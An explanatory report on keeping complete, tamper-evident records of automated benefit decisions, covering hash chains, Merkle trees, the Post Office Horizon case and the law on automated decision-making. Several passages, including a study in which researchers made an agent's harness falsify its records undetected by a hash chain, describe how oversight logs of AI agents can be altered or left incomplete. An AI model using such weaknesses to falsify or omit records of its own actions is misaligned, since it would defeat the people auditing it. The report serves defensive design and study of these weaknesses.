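A perfect record of Brandt's claim would not explain why the city used the tax office's total in the first place. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations record the whole process around a system, so that others can assess it. They call this reviewability. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges usually examine how an authority reached a decision and leave aside whether they would have decided differently. They wrote mainly about machine learning, but their four stages also fit Brandt's rule-based program:

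| Stage | What Cobbe and colleagues want on record | What it could explain about Brandt's award |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, contracts, impact assessments | Why the city accepted the tax total as income |
| Model building | Data, design choices, tests | Whether anybody tested a claim with back pay |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, what users saw, what followed | How the €200 arose and took effect |
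| Investigation | Audits, their findings, disclosures | Whether somebody had already reported the fault |

Australia's unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments show why the earlier stages matter. An investigator could have answered most of the seven questions from a log of one cancellation, but could not have learned from it why nobody had adapted the software to the amended law. The investigator would have needed the two agencies' records of how they understood the amendment.

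Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. In Poland's employment offices, for instance, someone reading only the formal rules would not have learned that some managers forbade overrides.

Under the framework, records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, but it prescribes no format, and the paper reports no trial of it. An agency also has to choose what to record before it knows what will go wrong. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where people don't think to record something that later turns out to matter. The city can reduce this risk by going through past failures, such as Robodebt, and checking whether its own records would have revealed the cause.

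### Personal data in the log

Detailed logging is in tension with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, says in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) that Chinook stores no client data, which it calls a "privacy-centric approach" that avoids creating another database. This benefits applicants, but the same policy removed the record of what officers had seen. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that recording everything creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and can leave investigators with too much material to search.

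The city can often keep enough evidence without storing much data. It needs to record the €1,500, the month and the source in Brandt's log, but not the rest of her tax file. It can show what the caseworker saw by storing the displayed values and the version of the screen layout, which takes less space and reveals less than a video of the screen.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for health care, stores pointers to patient records together with a hash of the context. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. This avoids a second copy of the patient's file, but it works only if the original system keeps old versions. If the tax office overwrites €1,500 with €1,000, the hash will show that something changed, but it doesn't contain the old amount. A simple hash also doesn't conceal a number like this, because anyone can calculate the hash of every whole-euro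 amount up to €5,000 and look for the match. To prevent this, the city needs to add a secret key to the calculation.

*Agent-Native Applications* suggests redaction, time limits and summaries for the traces that agents leave. Redaction suits details that played no part in the decision, such as a bank account number in a retrieved document. Summaries are riskier because the writer may leave out a fact that later matters. The city should therefore keep the full entries at least until the appeal period ends. If it keeps records for longer, it can give a reason for each type, as the DWP does in its *Customer Records Retention Schedule* (2026). For example, the DWP keeps certain paid Access to Work cases for 84 months because of payment audit requirements.

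Some conflicts are about who can see a record, not whether it should exist. Universal credit claimants who make a new claim lose access to the journal of messages from their old one. The DWP told Mears and Howes that one reason was to stop a new partner from seeing information about a previous partner. That is a good reason to restrict the new partner's access, but it doesn't justify hiding claimants' own messages from them. So the city's log should have separate views for Brandt, her caseworker and an auditor, and record who opens it.

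Staff have privacy interests too. A log that shows when caseworker 17 opened each payslip is useful at an appeal, but a manager could also use it to rank caseworkers by speed. Some would then leave files open to look thorough, and the times would become worthless as evidence. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which most of those who saw record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

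The city can lower this risk by logging when a caseworker opens and decides a claim, without recording every keystroke. Managers could see average times for a team, and an appeals officer could see individual times only for the claim under appeal. Working notes also deserve some protection. The judge in Mehrara's case thought that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read every passing thought an official wrote down, and officials who expect courts to read their notes may stop writing them. The city could delete private notes once the appeal period ends, as long as the log keeps the caseworker's final reasons and everything the system displayed.

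## How to make a log complete and hard to alter

In the autonomous version of Ilse Brandt's claim, the log shows that a manager raised the referral threshold on 20 April, which is why no caseworker saw her file. Someone who wants to hide this could delete the entry after she appeals. The program might also have failed to write the entry or written the wrong figure. In each case, the appeals officer would have no reason to doubt the log.

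A supplier who promises a "secure log" may be protecting the city against only one of these problems. The city needs a log with four properties:

| Property | How Brandt's log could lack it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Somebody edits or deletes an entry later | Linked hashes, with a copy of the latest one outside the city |
| Complete | The program pays her without writing an entry | No payment without an entry, sequence numbers, comparison with bank and postal records |
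| True | The entry says €400, but the program computed €200 | A second record that the program doesn't write |
| Readable years later | Nobody can open the file or check its signatures | Documented formats, preserved software and keys, renewed signatures |

A tamper-evident log lets others detect later changes, so the term covers only the first row. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that a log's operator may be dishonest. They accept that nobody can stop such an operator from destroying records, and aim to ensure that auditors notice.

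### Three entries in a chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash, and always gives the same hash for the same data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry in Brandt's log is the referral threshold of €600. The previous hash is set to zero, so the first hash is the remainder of 600 divided by 97, which is 18. The next entry is the €1,000 on her form, and 7 × 18 + 1,000 = 1,126 gives a hash of 59. For the €200 award, 7 × 59 + 200 = 613 gives a hash of 31.

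After she appeals, somebody changes the income on her form to €1,500, so that the mistake looks like hers:

| Entry | Original number | Stored hash | Number after the change | Hash recomputed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral threshold | 600 | 18 | 600 | 18 |
| Income on Brandt's form | 1,000 | 59 | 1,500 | 74 |
| Award | 200 | 31 | 200 | 39 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a hash of 74 for the form, but the hash in the log is 59. If the forger replaces the 59 with 74, the award's hash no longer matches. If the forger replaces that hash too, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 31, can detect the change.

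The toy function doesn't protect the log, because an income of €1,097 would also give 59. With a real hash function, the forger can't find another value that gives the same hash, but can still recompute the whole chain or delete its last entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling and recording what AI agents do, adds a sequence number to each entry, so a deletion in the middle leaves a visible gap. Even with sequence numbers, a complete rewrite can be detected only with a copy of the latest hash kept outside the log.

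### Twenty hashes for a million records

Proving that one entry belongs to a long hash chain takes a lot of data, because the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to a hash they already trust. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their design, which uses a Merkle tree, needs 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

To build a Merkle tree, the computer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Suppose there are eight records and the city wants to prove that record 3 is among them. It gives the auditor record 3 and three hashes, which cover record 4, records 1 and 2 together, and records 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. If anyone has changed record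 3, the two won't match.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. Starting from one record, 20 doublings give 2^20 = 1,048,576 records, so the proof for one record among about a million takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, about as much data as a short paragraph of text. Brandt's lawyer could use the proof to check her entry without seeing any other tenant's.

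A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose Monday's root covers four records and Tuesday's covers seven. The city also supplies a hash of records 5 to 7. If the auditor combines this hash with Monday's root and gets Tuesday's root, Monday's four records are still in place. This example follows *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, which describes public logs of the certificates that browsers use to confirm which website they have reached.

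The operator of a Certificate Transparency log regularly issues a signed tree head, which contains the time, the number of records and the root. Only the operator can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. Brandt's city could sign a tree head every night and send it to an outside witness, such as the national audit office.

A dishonest operator can still sign two versions of the log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the solution to other work. Crosby and Wallach want auditors to exchange the signed statements they receive, or the operator to publish them where everyone sees the same one. The city could also print the latest root on each decision letter, which would give Brandt evidence that the city can't edit.

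The witness has to ask each time for proof that the new tree includes the old one, because the log reveals tampering only if somebody checks it. The witness also can't protect an entry before a tree head covers it. If the city signs only at midnight, somebody could change the 02:10 award at noon without leaving a trace. Signing every hour would close most of that gap with little extra work.

Many recent proposals adapt these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies the log design of Certificate Transparency to agents' actions, and *NovaFabric* (2026) adds timestamps from a trusted service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), others must still trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's domain, but a timestamping service or a public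 log may serve a similar purpose to a blockchain. For a city, an audit office seems the better choice, because a blockchain can preserve the city's hashes but somebody still has to check that each new tree extends the last.

### A perfect seal on a false record

Hashes protect an entry only once it is in the log. They can't show that the program logged every event or that an entry was true when the program wrote it. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals.

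Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a hash chain with programming agents. The software that connects an agent's language model to its tools usually writes the record of the agent's work. The researchers added a hash chain to one such program and made the program falsify its record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

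The researchers also found gaps in the logs that they had not created. When a model sent several tool calls at once, a widely used program called SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. These refusals, along with others caused by faulty tool calls, affected 19 of 28 runs in one part of the study, though each record still looked complete.

Comparing a log with a second record is a better way to detect alterations than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and gave readers the altered and original versions separately. The language model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. When the researchers instead compared records with a separate ledger of the messages between program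 and model, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers made the alterations themselves, in test tasks, so a benefits office shouldn't expect the same rates, but comparison should still work better than reading alone.

Records can match and still mislead. The city's log and the tax office's log both correctly show €1,500 for Brandt, but neither mentions the back pay, so the city has to keep the payslip, or a copy, as well as the log.

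### Making missing entries visible

The best way to prevent missing entries is to let nothing take effect until it is logged. Certificate Transparency is meant to work this way. If browsers reject unlogged certificates, the companies that issue certificates have to log them. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, puts proof of logging in the certificate itself, along with signatures from outside parties that check the log.

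In Brandt's city, the payment system could require proof that an award is in the log before it accepts the payment order. A broken log would then stop everyone's housing benefit, so the city would need a fallback, such as two officials who can jointly release payments and enter them in the log afterwards. This control also would not help a tenant whose claim the software loses, because there is no payment to block.

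Staff can use sequence numbers to find lost claims if the city assigns the numbers when applications arrive. If 500 applications come in on Monday and the log later has outcomes for only 497, staff can see from the missing numbers which three to look for. If the software assigned a number only when it made a decision, a lost claim would leave no gap in the sequence.

The city should also compare the log with records that the benefits software does not write, checking individual entries as well as totals. Suppose the log lists 498 payments for one day and the bank sent 500. The totals differ by only two, but comparing entries might reveal four payments that are missing from the log and two logged payments that the bank never sent. The city can check decision notices the same way against the print shop's list of letters.

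Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks organisations to make their claims precise before anyone examines the records. Each claim should name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. Brandt's city might claim that in May an official approved every award that was lower than the tenant's own figures implied. If the approval records are complete, one such award without an approval would disprove the claim. To support it, the city would have to show that no award is missing from the records and that each of these lower awards was approved.

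If the city has lost the approval records for one night, an auditor can't tell whether officials approved that night's awards. Zhao would have the auditor call the question undecidable, name the missing records, and report the loss as a separate fault. This is fair because a missing record doesn't prove that nobody approved the award, and the city shouldn't benefit from having lost it. Zhao illustrates the method with an invented case and has not yet tested it.

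A second record is of little use if the same person can edit both. The staff who run the benefits software should therefore not administer the log, and neither group should control the bank's payment list. The software may add entries but must not be able to change or delete them. For an AI agent, the systems it uses should preferably write the entries, so that the mail server records each email and the payment system records each order. Administrators could still collude, which is another reason to have an outside witness.

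### Opening the log in ten years

Laurie and colleagues describe how to close a log when its signature method becomes obsolete. The operator stops accepting entries, publishes a final signed tree head, and keeps the log available until the certificates in it have expired or appear in other logs. Benefit decisions have no such expiry date, so while the old method is still safe, the city should hash the whole log again with a newer one and have the witness sign the result. The city also has to preserve the software that opens the files, a description of each field, and the keys to any encrypted content.

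Data protection rules may require the city to delete old personal data, and it has to do so without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so auditors can still verify the chain. Afterwards, the city can prove that it made a decision and what the outcome was, but nobody can reconstruct the reasons for it.

An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*), is nearly complete. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. Zhao still listed it at that stage at the end of September, when a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. CEN/CENELEC's listing for the European adoption of 24970, *prEN ISO/IEC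 24970*, gave June 2027 as the publication date. A city that buys software before then should write the four properties into the contract.

### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

In the UK, people went to prison because nobody properly checked a computer's records. The records came from Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, which was not AI. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, were held responsible for any shortfall it showed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon data. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions in May 2024.

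A group of 555 subpostmasters had already sued the Post Office. One question before the court was whether faults in Horizon could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court held that the software contained bugs, errors and defects. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), stress how much the outcome depended on careful expert and factual evidence in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*.

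Fujitsu, the company that supported Horizon, had some of the evidence all along in its archive of branch transaction data. The Post Office could request extracts, but in many prosecutions it did not. Subpostmasters could not search the archive themselves.

The branch accounts also didn't reliably show who had made an entry. For years, the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. The High Court found that Fujitsu staff could do so without the subpostmaster knowing. *Draft Witness Statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth* includes a drafting note that lists two kinds of remote access, "balancing transactions" and privileged access. To rule out outside interference in a particular branch, an investigator would need a log of every change Fujitsu's staff made there, not just a list of their login times.

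A hash chain would not have prevented these injustices. If a bug duplicated a payment, or an engineer inserted a transaction through an approved tool, the chain would have preserved the wrong entry along with the rest. Comparing Horizon's records with those of banks and suppliers, and giving subpostmasters access to the results, would have been more useful.

The law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge the figures. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use a statement it had produced. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held much of that evidence.

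Reform has been slow. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) presented proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested, but the ministry did not open its 12-week call for evidence on the presumption until January 2025. The ministry's announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, warned that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. It suggested that the law might treat a text message differently from the output of a specialised system. It also blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a change in the presumption would not prevent.

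The presumption made subpostmasters find faults in a system they couldn't inspect. The ministry is right that no rule of evidence can stop a prosecutor from hiding a fault, but a new rule could exempt text messages and still require anyone who relies on accounting software to disclose its known faults and say who could change the data. This would have helped subpostmasters in court even if Horizon had stayed the same.

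Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls reform urgent, citing revelations that a bug in the courts' own IT system caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost. As of September 2026, the official page for the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still described it as a closed call for evidence.

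### A test with an outsider

An official can do a quick check of the records by answering the appeals officer's seven questions for ten closed claims. For a stricter test, Brandt's city could ask an auditor from another city to answer the same questions for 100 decisions, using the stored records without asking the staff.

The auditor should draw the decisions at random from the bank's payment list and the register of incoming applications. If they drew from the log, they would never pick a decision that was missing from it. They need the register because refused applicants don't appear on the payment list.

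To score the answers, the city needs evidence that the auditor has not seen. Tenants' copies of letters and bank statements can confirm the amounts, but they don't show what a caseworker had on the screen. The city could include 20 invented claims among the 100. An observer would note what happened as staff or software processed those 20, and the auditor would get only the log.

The auditor should also state which record supports each answer and who wrote it, and a second person should check this. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, language models often identified the fault in a run correctly, but they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

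The city should test auditors with some deliberately damaged records, using copies of a few invented claims. Zhao suggests deleting fields, entries or the independent record, and re-signing a shortened log so that it looks intact. A good auditor will report that the records are not enough to answer the question instead of making a confident guess.

Suppose that, excluding the damaged copies, the auditor reconstructs 80 of 100 decisions correctly, gets 5 wrong, and can't establish what happened in the other 15. The success rate is 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. The city should report all three counts, because a wrong reconstruction can mislead an appeals officer, who could look elsewhere for evidence if told that the decision couldn't be reconstructed. At two hours per decision, the test would take one person about 27 working days.

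The city should include some decisions from several years ago, because the log may be readable for last month's claims but not for older ones. It should also report advisory and autonomous decisions separately. If the auditor can reconstruct 90% of the autonomous decisions but only 60% of the advisory ones, the log probably records too little of what caseworkers saw and did, which bank statements can't show.

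## What the law requires of each type of system

Whether the city could legally let software make Ilse Brandt's €200 award depends on the country and the kind of software, and often on whether the law treats the award as the software's decision or an official's. Data protection law covers any program that processes personal data, including the city's rule-based one, but the EU's AI Act excludes systems that only apply rules written by people.

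### May a machine decide at all?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A housing-benefit award has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice reads the right as a general prohibition, so it protects Brandt even if she never objects.

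An organisation may automate a decision under three exceptions: a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A benefits office will usually need authorisation in law, because it has no contract with its claimants and a tenant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent.

Germany's general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement in the matter. A law that says an authority "may" cut a payment gives it discretion. Under the German rule, the Australian amendment that changed "must" to "may" would have ended the automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments.

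For social benefits, by contrast, section 31a of Book X of Germany's Social Code allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. But the authority must still consider relevant facts that the claimant has stated and the automated procedure would miss. Brandt's payslip seems to be such a fact, so a German city that ignored it would probably have acted unlawfully, even though the law allowed a computer to make the award.

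Finland changed its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may now automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already done that consideration. An official could therefore decide whether Brandt's €500 counts as back pay and leave the calculation and the award to the software. People must write the processing rules in advance and base them on the law, which in effect stops a machine-learning model from deciding by patterns it found in past cases. The claimant must normally be able to ask for a correction free of charge, and a person must handle the request.

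The UK used to generally prohibit significant decisions made by software alone, but now generally permits them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. An organisation may take most such decisions if it tells people about them, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the decision and have a person look at it. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Benefits law had already allowed automation, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

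This change moves the main chance to intervene from before the decision to after it. That suits people who notice a mistake and have time to complain, but by then the city would have paid Brandt too little.

Australia has no general prohibition on automated government decisions, but an agency needs express authority in legislation before software can make a decision under that legislation. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, says such a provision must nominate, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility for the decision. The law then usually treats the software's decision as that person's own. Parliamentary committees check whether the software would apply fixed criteria to decisions that officials should make on the merits of each case.

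These authorisations have accumulated one statute at a time. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a 2024 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counts 46 in primary legislation. One of the oldest, added to social security law in 2001, lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Some of the later provisions include safeguards, while others only grant the power.

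Australia may now go further than Germany would in automating decisions. A bill to reform the NDIS, the disability support scheme, included a power for computers to make "evaluative determinations", which involve discretion and judgement, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill lacked proper safeguards against unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review.

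| Place | Starting point | Decisions that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Prohibited unless a contract, a law or consent allows it | Left to the authorising law |
| Germany, general rule | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Software may not decide |
| Germany, social benefits | Allowed unless the case needs an official | An official should handle the case |
| Finland | Allowed under rules that people wrote in advance | An official must assess that part first |
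| UK | Allowed with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | No general ban in data protection law |
| Australia | Allowed with express authority in legislation | Closer scrutiny in Parliament, but no general ban |

### A letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 case, helps explain why Australia insists on express authority. A tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich saying the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included interest. Pintarich paid, but the office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

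Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. The officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, so the letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that people should be able to rely on what an authority tells them.

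The majority's rule can protect people, because an agency without statutory authority can't impose whatever its computer produces. But the rule also lets the agency disown its letter, and it makes a challenge harder if the person needs a "decision" to challenge. Suppose Brandt received an automated €200 award in a country with this rule and no law that authorised the software. Months later, the city might tell her that it had never decided her claim. A provision that treats the output as an official's decision removes this problem, but it doesn't make a wrong output lawful, as the job seekers' cancellations showed.

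### When a score counts as the decision

The rules so far depend on knowing who made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which this was unclear. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses statistics to calculate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

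The Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to the woman, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the score worked.

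Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a public body. Austria's employment service had developed a statistical model that sorted job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, but counsellors made the final decision. The court held that the model's score could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and sent the case back to the lower court to establish whether it did.

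If Brandt's city let a contractor calculate "suggested awards" and its caseworkers nearly always adopted them, the contractor's calculation could fall under Article 22, even though the city's organisation chart lists the system as advisory. The word "strongly" is hard to apply because the Court set no percentage, and the rate of agreement would be a poor test anyway. A court would do better to ask what happened to the wrong suggestions, but few offices could answer that question.

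### What an official must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to both advisory and autonomous systems if they are "high-risk". This category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The system's developer has to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

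- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case, or not use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover information, authority and technical means, but they cover time only implicitly, as part of "support" or of effective oversight. A city could therefore give its caseworkers every control on the list but only a minute per claim, and argue that it had complied. A regulator should reject that argument, but could do so more easily if the Act mentioned workload.

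In a benefits office, a button that only cuts the power would not be enough to reach a "safe state". A robot arm is usually safe when it stops moving, but Brandt's city also needs its fallback process. Reversing an output also doesn't undo all the consequences of the decision. The Act gives an official a way to replace €200 with €400, but leaves the late-rent fee and other consequences to national law.

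These requirements would not apply to Brandt's program, because it only applies rules that people wrote. They might also not apply to a language model that only reads her payslip and leaves the calculation to an ordinary program. The AI Act exempts some systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", and its recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The model could still misread the wage and cause a wrong award. The case for the exemption is therefore weakest where a small extraction task determines the whole result, and the city should test the extraction as if it were high-risk.

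Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids the problem of definition. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, including rule-based software. It is an internal policy for federal departments rather than a statute, so it would not bind a city. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system in one of four levels:

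| Level | Likely effects of a decision | May the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Likely to be reversible, and short-term | Yes |
| III | Hard to reverse, and ongoing | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and permanent | No, a person must make the final decision |

This is more useful than a single division between high-risk and other systems, because it ties human involvement to the harm a mistake would do. But the assessment depends on which mistake the department considers. An underpayment of €200 looks like level II, since the city can pay the money back. If Brandt loses her flat before the city repays her, the effects belong in level III. An office should rate a system by the worst result that is reasonably likely, and count the months an appeal takes as part of the harm.

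From level III upwards, the Directive also requires specific points in the process at which people can intervene. Without them, a rule that a person must make the final decision could add an approval step that doesn't correct any errors.

In the United States, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, M-25-21, governs federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to government services, even if a human oversees the system. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its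 chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The duty to stop using a system is stronger than a duty to install a stop button because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement during a crisis. Its weak point is that an official in the same agency that wants to keep the system can waive it, so the rule's effect depends on how many waivers agencies grant and whether outsiders can see the reasons.

### Logs that expire before the appeal

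Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The records have to help identify risks and support monitoring of the system, both of which concern its general behaviour. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, whose logs must show who verified a match. A benefits system's log could therefore comply without showing whether a warning appeared on the caseworker's screen or whether the caseworker opened the payslip.

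Articles 19 and 26 set the retention period. Both the developer and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Suppose the software decides Brandt's claim on 12 May and the city deletes its logs after exactly six months. The log is gone by mid-November. That is enough for an ordinary objection, which she would have to make within a month in many places, but not for much else:

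| Who needs the log | Time since the decision | Still there after six months? |
|---|---|---|
| A German claimant who objects on time | Up to 1 month | Yes |
| A German claimant whose letter did not explain how to object | Up to 1 year | No |
| A UK claimant with a good reason for a late request | Up to 13 months | No |
| The lawyers who noticed Australia's unlawful cancellations | About 17 months after the first ones became unlawful | No, for the early cases |
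| The Australian officials who first contacted those affected | Up to about 38 months | No |
| A German office that corrects an old benefit decision and pays arrears | Four years or more | No |

The log can be deleted before the appeals officer reaches an objection, even one made on time, because the officer may take more than five months to get to it. So the city should suspend deletion as soon as somebody objects. If nobody objects, the retention period should start when the last ordinary chance to challenge the decision has passed.

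Six months is only a minimum, and the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" probably require more from a benefits office. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log deleted before a late appeal is not appropriate to a system whose decisions people can appeal. But a city that copies the Act's only number for keeping logs into its software contract will not find out whether six months is enough until somebody sues. The EU could solve this by tying the minimum to the appeal period in national law.

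The entries are cheap to store. If the city decides 500 claims a day, 250 days a year, it makes 625,000 decisions in five years. At 10 kilobytes each, without copies of documents, the entries would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Data minimisation does limit what the city can keep, but a possible appeal is a good reason to keep the entries about Brandt's award.

People's right to an explanation also makes records necessary. In a February 2025 judgment about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible account of how the organisation used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. The city could tell Brandt that with an income of €1,000, the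 award would have been €400, but only if it still has the €1,500 figure and the rule that was in force.

This right applies to automated decisions covered by Article 22. If a caseworker had genuinely assessed Brandt's claim and adopted the €200 figure, the GDPR would not entitle Brandt to the same explanation of the software's role in the decision, although other law might require the city to give its reasons.

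### The ten-second click

A city can therefore try to avoid Article 22 with little staff time. Suppose it makes 500 awards a day. If it fully automates them, it needs a law that authorises this and includes safeguards. If a caseworker instead spends 10 seconds clicking "approve" on each award, the work takes less than an hour and a half a day, and the city can call the software a support tool. Checking each claim properly, at 12 minutes, would take 100 hours a day, or more than 13 caseworkers. The law is meant to encourage proper checking, but on paper the system has the same status either way.

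The city may be acting in good faith. A manager may believe that a person who sees every award will notice the bad ones, although the evidence on human review gives little support for that belief.

Under the European data protection authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful, and the person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK has since written this idea into statute. Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test has to consider how far profiling produced the result. The government can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful, which could make the test clearer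 or weaker.

The caseworker who has 400 claims a day and only an "approve" button would fail this test, so the award would count as solely automated. An official who can see the payslip, has 12 minutes for the case and can enter €400 would normally pass. An official who signs the decision but is not allowed to change the calculated result, as in Australian aged care, would probably fail under the European guidelines, at least where the calculation settles the outcome.

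The hard cases fall between advisory and autonomous systems, and their outcome may depend on who has to prove what. Drivers for Uber, the ride-hailing company, claimed in the Netherlands that its software had in effect dismissed them for suspected fraud. Uber replied that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

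This is a private dispute, but the same article binds a benefits office. It is sensible to make the organisation prove that its review was real, because it designs the screen, sets the workload and holds the records. A city whose log contains only "accepted, 10:39" will struggle to prove that. If it deleted the log after six months, it may have deleted evidence it needed to defend itself.

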